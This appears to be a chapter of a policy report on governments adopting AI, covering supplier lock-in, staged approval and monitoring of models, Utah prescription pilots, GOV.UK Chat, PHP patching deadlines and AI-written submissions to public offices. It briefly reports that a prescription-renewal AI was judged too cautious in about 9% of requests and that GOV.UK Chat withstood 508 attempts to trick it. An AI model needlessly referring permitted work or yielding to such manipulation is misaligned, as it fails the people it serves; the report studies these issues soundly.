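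A long contract is useful when it binds the supplier more than the buyer. OpenAI has to offer its discount for 27 months, but agencies have no minimum spend and can leave at any time. GSA also reviews progress after a year. A supplier may offer a lower price for a firm commitment, and the agency can compare that saving with what it would lose by being unable to switch. Very short contracts create more work, since with one-year contracts an eight-month procurement would occupy an office for most of every year. Optional extensions avoid much of that work.

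### What dependence on one supplier can cost

Good terms with a supplier can't protect an agency if its own government bans the product. The Pentagon had planned to add Claude to GenAI.mil. As Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026), Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and uses connected with lethal autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes. In early 2026, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove the company's products from all national security systems.

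The courts then disagreed. In August, a federal district judge called the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless". In September, an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The ruling still stood in mid-November. Meanwhile, GSA was expanding its discount on Claude for other agencies. A manager could not have predicted from the model's quality whether staff would still be allowed to use it at the end of the year.

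The dispute also shows that the Pentagon's buying rules conflict. The January memo requires contracts to allow "any lawful use", which prevents a supplier from vetoing a military decision. But the rule also excludes companies that insist on limits, and having fewer suppliers makes it harder to always have the latest models. GenAI.mil offered only Gemini for nearly nine months, until ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on the same day.

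Suppose an office uses one model for 10,000 cases a month and saves five minutes on each, or about 830 hours a month. If it suddenly loses the model and needs six months to test and approve another, it loses 5,000 hours of savings. Keeping a second supplier's model tested and approved might take 500 hours a year. If that model does the work equally well, keeping it ready saves time on average when the chance of losing the first one is above 10% a year. Even with a common interface, the office can't switch to a model that it has no permission to use.

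## Approving systems and re-testing them when models change

When a supplier replaces the model in an approved system, the agency can either run a version that nobody has approved or repeat the whole approval process and fall further behind. It can avoid both problems if its original approval covers a use of the system and specifies which changes are allowed and which tests each new version must pass.

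The approving official first works out how much harm an error could do. Staff then test the system, launch it in stages and monitor it. The approval should also specify how staff will re-test a changed model and how they can return to the previous one.

### Start with the harm an error can do

US federal policy puts extra requirements on high-impact uses of AI, where the output is a principal basis for a serious decision. A system can do serious harm without meeting that definition. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had flagged in 2024 as affecting rights or safety but no longer counted as high-impact in 2025. Agencies excluded more than half of these because the output was not the principal basis for a decision. The 32 include systems that sort threats at FBI field offices. If such a system ranks a real threat too low, an agent may not read it in time, even though a person formally makes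 every decision.

It is safer to ask what happens if nobody notices an error, and whether anyone could undo the damage.

| Use | Possible error | If nobody notices | Sensible starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of internal meetings | Leaves out a decision | Colleagues correct it later | Short test, then general use |
| Answers to the public about rules | Gives a wrong income limit | Someone loses money they could have claimed | Staged launch, with links to the official text |
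| Reductions in benefits | Counts the same income twice | A family can't pay its rent | A caseworker decides every case |
| Prescriptions | Misses a drug interaction | A patient is injured | A physician approves every case at first |

The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) recommends starting with small, clearly defined, low-risk uses and warns that pilots can drift into live use without proper controls. An agency can prevent this by giving each pilot an end date, after which access stops unless someone approves the next stage.

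### GOV.UK Chat took 32 months from prototype to release

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using the British government's published guidance and makes no decisions about anyone. The Government Digital Service still tested it for years between building the first prototype in July 2023 and releasing it to users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026.

| Date | Stage | Users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
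| Late 2023 | Test with invited users | Hundreds | not given |
| From November 2024 | Website pilot | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| 2025 | App pilot, four weeks | 641 | 2,670 |
| 26 March to mid-May 2026 | Release in the app without publicity | More than 7,800 | More than 15,000 |

Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70% of users found the system's answers useful, but that the answers were not accurate enough for an official site and the system sometimes hallucinated. User approval alone would have been a poor reason to launch, because people who ask about a rule often can't tell whether the answer is right.

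GOV.UK Chat's accuracy has risen from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) by the Government Digital Service (GDS). Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published content, so many of the remaining 10% are incomplete rather than false. GDS credits both its own data scientists and better models, but does not separate their effects. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that the tool first used the same technology as ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's Claude. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how, over the same period, the team split long pages into coherent sections, ranked current guidance higher and added checks before and after the model writes an answer.

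The newer models were stronger but slower, and a test that measured only accuracy would have missed the slowdown. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and users in tests were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster ones. Showing the first words while the model is still writing would help, but GDS would have to redesign some of its safety checks.

It is unclear whether users have become more satisfied. In the latest survey 64% were satisfied, compared with just under 65% in 2023. The new figure appears to come from the 45 survey responses that GDS lists for the app pilot, and with so few responses it could be off by about 14 points.

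Much of the long wait was justified because the 2023 version of GOV.UK Chat was not accurate enough. The quiet release in March also let the team watch real use before the official launch on 14 May. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that performance stayed at the level of the pilot. GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of questions within its scope. If it answered the same share of the 15,000 questions it received in seven weeks, and 90% of those answers were accurate, about 1,300 were inaccurate.

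Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes one such error, which arose when The Times asked GOV.UK Chat how a £1,000 pay rise would affect tax-free childcare for someone on £99,000. The chatbot reportedly answered that the benefit would continue because no upper income limit applied at that level. The limit is £100,000 of adjusted net income, so the person might have remained eligible but could have lost the benefit with the next pay rise. In August, Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the tool experimental.

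### Staged autonomy in Utah

Utah goes further than Britain by letting AI systems act with less human review as their record grows, an approach called staged autonomy. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to suspend particular rules for a company during a trial. Bruce (2026) reported on 5 October 2026, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, that the state had approved a system from Nolla Health that writes new prescriptions for acne. It can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. Two other companies have pilots in which AI renews existing prescriptions.

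| Company | What the AI does | A clinician approves first | A clinician reviews afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla | New acne prescriptions | Patients 1–100 | Patients 101–500 | Weekly sample |
| Doctronic | Renewals of 191 drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | Random sample |
| Legion Health | Renewals of non-controlled drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly sample |

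The Legion Health row comes from the Utah Department of Commerce. The Doctronic figures come from Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check only 10% of cases in the second stage. Checking 10% of the next 1,000 cases would produce a tenth as much evidence as checking all of them.

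Doctronic has moved slowly. Seven months after the pilot began, physicians were still approving every renewal. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case and approved the recommendation about two thirds of the time, which brought the share approved by at least one physician to 97%.

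Physicians disagree among themselves, so 100% agreement with the AI would be an unrealistic target. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, which is a more useful comparison. But the sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

The AI sent the other 28% of requests to a clinician, and physicians considered it too cautious in 31% of those cases, or about 9% of all requests. One of Doctronic's chief executives says the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would save physicians' time, but the system would then approve requests it previously sent to a clinician. Utah should require a new test after such tuning even if the underlying model stays the same.

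In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot and complained that it had heard of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This addressed the fear of immediate harm well, but it did not explain why the board had no say in which drugs to include. The state has since removed one drug from the list, formed a working group with the board and asked for its help with about 40 new proposals.

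About three months into the Doctronic pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages (*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, from the Utah Department of Commerce). An agency that wants to know whether a pilot is worth expanding should measure waiting times and workload from the first day.

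### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose Nolla's physicians find no errors in the first 100 patients. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that the record can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three. If reviewers find no errors in 100 cases, they can rule out error rates above about 3%. If they find none in 500, they can rule out rates above about 0.6%. The limit is higher if they find any errors.

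| Cases reviewed | No errors | One error | Three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 1,250 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

A first stage with no errors would not rule out 300 wrong prescriptions if Nolla went on to treat 10,000 patients. That error rate may be tolerable for acne creams, which is a good reason to begin with them, but not for a drug that can cause internal bleeding.

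The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only three quarters, the limits after 100 and 500 clean cases rise to 4% and 0.8%. It also assumes that all cases are alike. Doctronic's first 250 patients average only about 1.3 for each of the 191 drugs. A drug that accounts for 0.2% of requests has a 61% chance of not appearing among them, so the state might let the AI renew it alone without having seen the AI handle a single request for it. Each drug, or at least each group of similar drugs, needs its own count of reviewed cases.

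Attacks are even less predictable. GOV.UK Chat blocked all 508 attempts in its pilots to trick it into an inappropriate answer. By the rule of three, this gives 95% confidence that similar attempts would succeed less than about 0.6% of the time, but attackers can switch to methods nobody tried in the pilots.

An agency should also decide in advance how many errors would send a system back a stage. Suppose staff review 400 cases after the system has handled them, and the sixth error returns the system to full approval. A good system that errs in 0.5% of cases would trigger this rule less than 2% of the time, while a poor one that errs in 3% would trigger it about 98% of the time. Without such a rule, managers who have already announced the next stage will be tempted to explain the errors away.

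### Monitoring after launch

Once a system works mostly alone, staff see only a sample of its decisions. The table assumes they check 20 random cases a week and recognise every error.

| Error rate | Chance that one weekly sample contains an error | Weeks until the chance of finding one reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 2 |
| 5% | 64% | 3 |
| 2% | 33% | 8 |
| 1% | 18% | 15 |

If a system makes 1,000 decisions a week with a 1% error rate, it could produce 150 wrong decisions before staff could count on finding one. Checking a larger sample of decisions helps most just after the model changes. If the error rate is 2%, checking 150 cases in the first week gives staff a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

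Random samples are only one source of evidence. GDS also monitors live answers automatically and flags possible problems for staff. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report monthly on renewals accepted and refused, how far it agrees with physicians, and complaints. Complaints can reveal a fault that affects a small group, which a random sample would probably miss, but they reveal less about errors in people's favour.

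### Approving changes in advance

Strictly, a clean record applies only to the version of the model that produced it. If Nolla's system treated 25 patients a week, it would reach the 500th in 20 weeks. If the company replaced the model every four months and the count restarted each time, no version would reach the last stage. If the count never restarted, the system could reach that stage with a model that no physician had reviewed. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla needs signatures from all parties to amend its safety protocol. Whether a new model requires an amendment depends on how precisely the protocol describes the old one.

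Medical device regulation offers a way to decide in advance which changes need a new application. Researchers quoted in Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* have considered whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should review Doctronic's system as a medical device. Makers of approved devices normally need to apply again for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the maker can then make the changes listed in the plan without a new application.

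The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, asks the maker to describe each planned change in enough detail for a reviewer to assess it. A protocol must set out which data the maker will use, how it will retrain and test the model, what results count as a pass, and how it will deliver the update and inform users. The maker must also assess the benefits and risks of each change, including how several changes might interact.

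A maker can't release a change under the plan if the new version fails the agreed tests. Changes that the plan doesn't describe fall under the ordinary rules, and a new intended use generally needs a new application. A significant change to the plan itself generally needs one too, since a maker could otherwise relax a test after failing it.

A benefits office could write a similar plan for an agent that drafts decisions about changes of circumstances:

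| Change | Allowed if the tests pass? |
|---|---|
| Newer model from an approved supplier | Yes |
| Clearer instructions to the agent | Yes |
| This year's benefit rates | Yes |
| A new type of case | No, new approval |
| Decisions sent without a caseworker's approval | No, new approval |
| Access to another department's records | No, new approval |
| An easier test | No, new approval |

The method suits a maker that trains its own model better than an office that rents one. The office may not know what the supplier changed, and a new model can behave in ways the old tests don't cover. At every change, the office's plan should therefore require the local test set, some new cases, and new attempts to mislead the system. The office also needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of a new version and time to refuse it.

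GDS scores GOV.UK Chat on six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and reliability. To pass, a change should improve at least one criterion without making any other worse. This rule is sensible because a gain in completeness could mask a loss of accuracy in an average score.

An office can test a new model with less staff time by running it alongside the old one, without acting on its results, and reviewing the cases where the two disagree. Suppose an office handles 4,000 cases a month and the models disagree on 5% of them. Reviewing those 200 cases at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours, while reviewing all 4,000 would take 1,000. If the new model is right in 140 of the disputed cases, the old one in 50 and neither in 10, switching would remove 140 errors a month and add 50. The office should read those 50 cases before it switches, because a few wrongly stopped payments could matter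 more than many corrected spellings. It also has to keep reviewing the random sample, because this comparison doesn't reveal errors that both models make.

### Keeping a way back

An agency can return to the old model only if the supplier still offers it and the agency has kept the old instructions and settings. Since the supplier will eventually withdraw the model, some staff must still be able to do the work by hand. If an agent does 10,000 five-minute checks a month, doing them by hand would take more than 800 hours a month, or about six people. An office that has moved all of those staff elsewhere has no practical way to switch the agent off.

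Going back also means correcting past decisions. If each decision is recorded with the model version and instructions behind it, staff can find the cases that a fault may have affected. Without that record, if they discover a fault after eight weeks at 1,000 decisions a week, they could have to reopen all 8,000 files.

Utah can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason, or remove a single drug, as it has done. Nolla's agreement bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output, so patients keep a legal remedy after the pilot ends.

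### How approval fails

US agencies must report pre-deployment testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeal processes for high-impact uses. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of this information. That doesn't prove that agencies skipped the tests, and the White House memo of April 2025 gave them a year to adopt its minimum practices. But outsiders can't tell whether a system is untested or just poorly documented, and a new official at the agency may not be able to either. An agency could prevent this by blocking the software from handling live cases until someone has filed the test results.

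The older scandals in Australia and the Netherlands did not involve language models, but they show what can happen when officials approve an automated process and ignore the warnings.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It took each recipient's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Their average income would be A$800 a fortnight, so they would appear to have hidden A$800 in each fortnight on benefits. Recipients then had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years before. In 2021, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

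The software did the arithmetic correctly, so it would have passed a test against its specification. But the specification was unlawful, a problem government lawyers had raised in 2014. Officials who approve a system therefore need to check that its rule is lawful, as well as checking the output. Test cases should include people with irregular incomes.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and often demanded back the entire benefit over small mistakes. From 2013, it used a self-learning model to pick applications for checking, and the model raised the risk scores of applicants without Dutch nationality. Officials who checked the selected files received no explanation of why the model had chosen them, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), so they had little chance of noticing that the selection was unfair.

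### Whether human review still works

Human review depends on people disagreeing with the system when it is wrong, and they often don't. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who classified breast images with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists of every experience level were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among the least experienced and 46% among the most experienced. The researchers planted the wrong suggestions, so the study measures how people respond to errors, not how often a real system makes them.

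Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading case files is a different task, but a caseworker who has just approved 99 correct drafts may well read the next one less carefully.

The next table applies similar rates to 1,000 cases, with ten minutes of review for each.

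| | Weaker system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 200 | 10 |
| Share that reviewers miss | 10% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 180 | 7 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 3 |
| Review time per error caught | 56 minutes | 24 hours |

The public is better off with the second system because fewer errors get through. But the reviewers now contribute very little to that result, and catching each error takes them about three working days. That is still worthwhile if the error would have made a family lose its home, but not if it would have caused an unnecessary letter. For low-harm cases, the office could check a sample and move most of the reviewers' time to proposed reductions, unusual files and cases on which two models disagree.

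Doctronic's physicians questioned 9% of the recommended renewals, so they were not approving everything automatically. But they were reviewing a small number of cases in a closely watched pilot, so their record is weak evidence of how a physician would review the hundredth renewal on an ordinary afternoon.

An agency can directly measure how much its reviewers over-trust the AI. Besides planting drafts with known errors, it can have reviewers decide some cases before they see the AI's proposal. If they reach the same result as the AI in 85% of those cases but approve its proposals in 98% of similar cases when they see them first, the proposals are swaying them. Reviewers also need the reasons behind each proposal and enough time to check them. If a careful check takes ten minutes and each reviewer approves 60 files an hour, the agency should require the same evidence it would demand for a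 system with no reviewer.

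## Handling the demand and the threats that others' AI creates

An institution that doesn't use AI still has to deal with people who do. Researchers and attackers use AI to find faults in the software behind public services, and residents, companies and lawyers use it to write to the offices that run them. As a result, staff have less time to fix each fault and more text to read.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

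About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2026, AI tools helped researchers show that two flaws in PHP, together known as PHP2Shell, were far more serious than its developers had thought. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) gives most of the history, and *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) covers the days after the fix. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

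| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | An outside audit finds signs of one flaw, but PHP's developers can't agree on a fix |
| 11 August 2026 | The security company Calif reports both flaws after a review with AI tools |
| 17 October | Amazon records the first attempted attack |
| 19–20 October | Rumours spread, and a video that Calif published by mistake circulates |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fix, and governments and companies take hundreds of websites offline |
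| 25 October | Several outside experts have worked out how to exploit the flaws |
| 26 October | CISA adds the flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities |
| 29 October | Deadline for US civilian agencies to install the fix |

The developers had put off a fix in 2024 partly because nobody knew how to use the flaw in a serious attack. AI helped overturn that judgement two years later. An agency that keeps a list of flaws it has decided to leave unfixed should review it regularly, because some of those decisions were right only given the tools available at the time.

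OpenAI and two security companies found the same flaws in their own audits. When several groups examine the same code with similar tools, its flaws are unlikely to stay secret for long. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, thinks the attackers of 17 October either stole details of the flaws or found them on their own.

The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the language, had 71 days between Calif's report and the fix, but most users had no time to prepare. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the right package. By 27 October, users had patched more than 10 million of 42 million internet-facing PHP services, or about a quarter. Many of the rest may never get the fix, because PHP's maintainers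 issued it only for version 8.2 and later. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might stay unpatched.

It is harder to say how many attacks succeeded. Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, treats success as established by 27 October. But Greig points out that CISA's list also includes flaws that attackers have only tried to use. Two security companies had also retracted claims of success. On 28 October, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported 24 compromised firewalls and a breach linked to hackers in China. Whittaker still concluded on 30 October that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass attacks.

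By December, security specialists were asking whether they had overreacted, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) takes up that question. The small number of known attacks doesn't settle it, because the largest hosting companies had received the fix in advance and the flaws were hard to exploit. The same alarm about an easier flaw could have ended much worse. An official deciding whether to shut down a website can compare the downtime directly. If a break-in would take the site offline for 30 days, a one-day shutdown is worthwhile when it has more than about a 3% chance of preventing one, even before counting stolen data.

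### Three days to install a fix

US civilian agencies already had a shorter deadline for fixing flaws when the PHP flaws appeared. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off low-risk ones. Agencies must now fix the worst flaws within three calendar days, whereas the earlier rule for known exploited flaws usually allowed two weeks. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) quotes a CISA official who called the directive a first response to the growing abilities of AI models.

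The deadline depends on four yes-or-no questions. The table condenses the 16 combinations of answers in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide for agencies that must apply the directive.

| Open to the internet | Attack can be automated | Attacker's control | Not on CISA's list | On CISA's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
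| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | No | Total or partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |

Suppose an agency ran a public website on PHP and judged on 21 October that the flaws could give an attacker total control. If it thought attackers could automate the attack, its deadline was 24 October. Otherwise it had until 4 November, but CISA's listing on 26 October then brought that deadline forward six days, to 29 October.

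Taking a system off the internet can extend the three-day deadline, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. According to the same summary, CISA would like agencies to decide within two hours of a listing whether it affects them, secure evidence and install the fix within 24 hours, and finish a report on possible intruders within 72. A small agency whose only system administrator doesn't work weekends can't meet this schedule without an on-call rota or a contractor.

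Most organisations are much slower than this. *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026) cites Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, which found that the median time to install a fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025. Tenable, which sells security software, puts the figure for the year before at 38%. Verizon's figures aren't specific to government, but they suggest that many public bodies would have to install fixes about 14 times as fast to meet a three-day limit.

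The directive binds only federal civilian agencies. AFCEA reports that CISA also encourages state and local bodies to follow it. Contractors must comply if their contracts require it. FedRAMP (2026) requires cloud suppliers to the government to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026. A local council outside these rules can still copy the cheapest part, which is to keep a current list of every system the public can reach, the software each one runs, and who can switch it off.

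### Fixes that cause outages

Hurried fixes can also do damage. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency in November 2026 to the patching of flaws that AI had found. Between 11 and 17 November, outages also hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and Apple, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

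The risk of an outage grows with the number of urgent fixes. If one fix in 50 breaks the service, an agency that installs 30 a year without testing has a 45% chance of at least one outage. With 120 a year, the chance is 91%. The agency could install each fix on one server in 20 first and wait six hours before continuing. Many faults would show up there, and the agency would still have 66 of its 72 hours left. Managers need to authorise this procedure in advance, since a committee that meets once a month can't be relied on to approve a fix within three days.

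### Replacing cryptography sooner than planned

Some protections take years to replace. Governments have been preparing to move to post-quantum cryptography, methods of encryption and digital signature designed to resist future quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST published its first three standards for these methods in August 2024. In March 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set out a schedule that gave organisations until 2028 to find the systems they had to change, until 2031 to make the most urgent changes and until 2035 to complete the rest.

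AI has now made that schedule look slow. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses don't affect the new US standards, but both brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. On 2 December, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. The UK's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

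Officials can't yet tell which of their systems are affected. Bloomingbit, citing the Financial Times, reported that the research does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. An emergency shutdown of every encrypted system would therefore make little sense. It would help officials to find out where each system uses cryptography and which supplier can change it, whichever algorithms turn out to be weak.

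A common planning rule, proposed by the cryptographer Michele Mosca, compares three periods. Data are at risk if

x + y > z

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the migration takes and z is the time until someone can break the present encryption. Health records that must stay secret for 20 years, in a system that takes four years to change, need encryption that lasts 24 years. A parking office whose records matter for one year needs only five. Nobody knows z, and the December announcement is a reason to assume a smaller value, so the health records should go first.

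An earlier end date also raises the yearly workload. A department migrating 160 systems from 2027 through 2035 would migrate about 18 a year. To finish by the end of 2030, it would have to migrate 40 a year while competing with every other department for the same few specialists. It can avoid some of that work by requiring the new standards in every new contract.

### What is known about AI-written submissions

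Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. Courts, planning departments and benefit offices face a similar problem when people can write a long letter in a minute with AI, but the evidence on how many such letters they receive is uneven.

Courts have the best-documented cases. In June 2025, the High Court in London ruled on two cases involving false citations. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. At five minutes each, checking 45 citations takes almost four hours. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about invented material, which had hundreds of entries by the end of 2025. It counts only falsehoods that a judge noticed and wrote about, so the number would also rise if judges checked more carefully. It does not include well-written filings with correct citations.

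The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, found applicants who had submitted more than 40 proposals in a single round, apparently with the help of AI. From September 2025, it limited each researcher to six a year. Only a few people submitted so many, so this doesn't show that applications as a whole had multiplied.

The evidence on planning objections is mostly anecdotal. The Guardian reported in November 2025 on Objector, a British service that uses AI to write objections for £45. Its price shows that objecting has become cheap, but not how many objections planning authorities receive. The largest known surge of consultation responses came before modern language models. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A single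 student had submitted over seven million of them with simple software. Language models could now word each of those comments differently, which would make them harder to group and discard.

Statistics on information requests and benefit appeals usually record how many cases arrive but not how people wrote them. A rise in cases may come from a new law, a backlog elsewhere or worse first decisions rather than from AI. An office can learn more by drawing 200 submissions at random each quarter and recording their length, the time staff spend on them, how many repeat another letter and how many cite something false. If an office still receives 1,000 letters a month but their length grows from two pages to six, and a page takes three minutes to read, staff need 200 more hours a month.

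More submissions can also mean that more people get what they are legally entitled to. Suppose appeals to a benefit office rise from 500 a year, of which 60% succeed, to 1,000, of which 45% succeed. The success rate falls, but the number of people who get a decision corrected rises from 300 to 450. If the office treated the extra 500 appeals as spam, it would wrong the 150 people (30%) whose appeals were justified.

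### A queue that grows by 5% a month

Suppose an office can handle 1,000 requests a month. It receives 900 in the first month and 5% more each month after that, so in month n it receives

900 · 1.05^(n − 1)

It keeps up for three months. In the fourth, it receives 1,042 requests and the backlog begins.

| Month | New requests | Backlog at month's end | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 992 | 0 | none |
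| 4 | 1,042 | 42 | 1 day |
| 6 | 1,149 | 284 | 9 days |
| 9 | 1,330 | 1,087 | 1.1 months |
| 12 | 1,539 | 2,488 | 2.5 months |
| 18 | 2,063 | 7,482 | 7.5 months |
| 24 | 2,764 | 16,214 | 16 months |

After six months, it looks as if a few weekends of overtime could clear the backlog. By the end of the second year, the office would need more than 16 months to clear it, even if no new requests arrived. Monthly requests have only tripled in that time, but the office can process only 1,000 a month, and the rest stay in the queue.

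The next table applies four possible responses from the first month, with invented but plausible effects.

| Response | Backlog begins | Backlog after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 4 | 2,488 |
| 20% more staff | Month 7 | 1,004 |
| Sorting, so that 30% of requests take a tenth of the time | Month 10 | 292 |
| A fee or limit that removes 20% of requests | Month 8 | 598 |
| Identity checks that remove 10% | Month 6 | 1,417 |
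| All four | Month 21 | 0 |

Even all four together postpone the backlog by only 17 months. To keep up, the office would have to handle 5% more requests every month, or 80% more every year, until the growth slows. Real growth will slow at some point, since a town has only so many residents with something to appeal, but the office can't know in advance when.

### What each response costs in fairness and access

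**Automated sorting** saves the most time in this example. Software can group similar letters, as the British government's Consult tool does with consultation responses. People with unusual cases bear most of the risk because their letters fit no category. Staff therefore need to check a sample from every group. Sorting letters by whether AI wrote them is a poor idea. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on essays by people who had learned English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. Newer detectors may be much better, but claimants do nothing wrong by using a chatbot to write clear English.

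**Fees** reduce demand quickly but also deter people with good cases. Britain introduced fees of up to £1,200 for employment tribunals in 2013, and claims fell by about two thirds. The share of claims that succeeded also fell, so the fees had not filtered out weak claims. The Supreme Court ruled them unlawful in 2017 because they prevented access to justice. **Limits** on the number of submissions are fairer to people without money, and a limit like the six research proposals a year affects few applicants. The same limit on benefit appeals would restrict a charity that files them for hundreds of clients, unless the office counted each client separately.

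**Identity checks** would have stopped many of the fake American comments, some of which used real people's names without their knowledge, but they also block legitimate users. The National Audit Office found that in February 2019 only 48% of people who tried to prove their identity through the UK government's Verify service succeeded, against a forecast of 90%. An office that adds a check should therefore also let people use its service by telephone or in person, and should not demand identification where the law allows anonymous comments.

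**Hiring more staff** excludes nobody, but it costs money and the new staff arrive late. In the example, every 5% of extra capacity delays the backlog by about a month. If hiring takes five months and the office asks for people when the backlog begins in month 4, they start in month 9, when requests are a third above the office's original capacity. The office could have asked earlier, because requests rise by about 90 between the first month and the third, roughly twice the difference that chance alone would typically produce.

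## Writing rules that keep up with capabilities

An office with a growing queue can change its own procedures, but only a legislature can change the law the office applies. Legislatures can't amend a law each time a better model comes out. They can write rules that still work when the models have changed, or try to slow the development of new models.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

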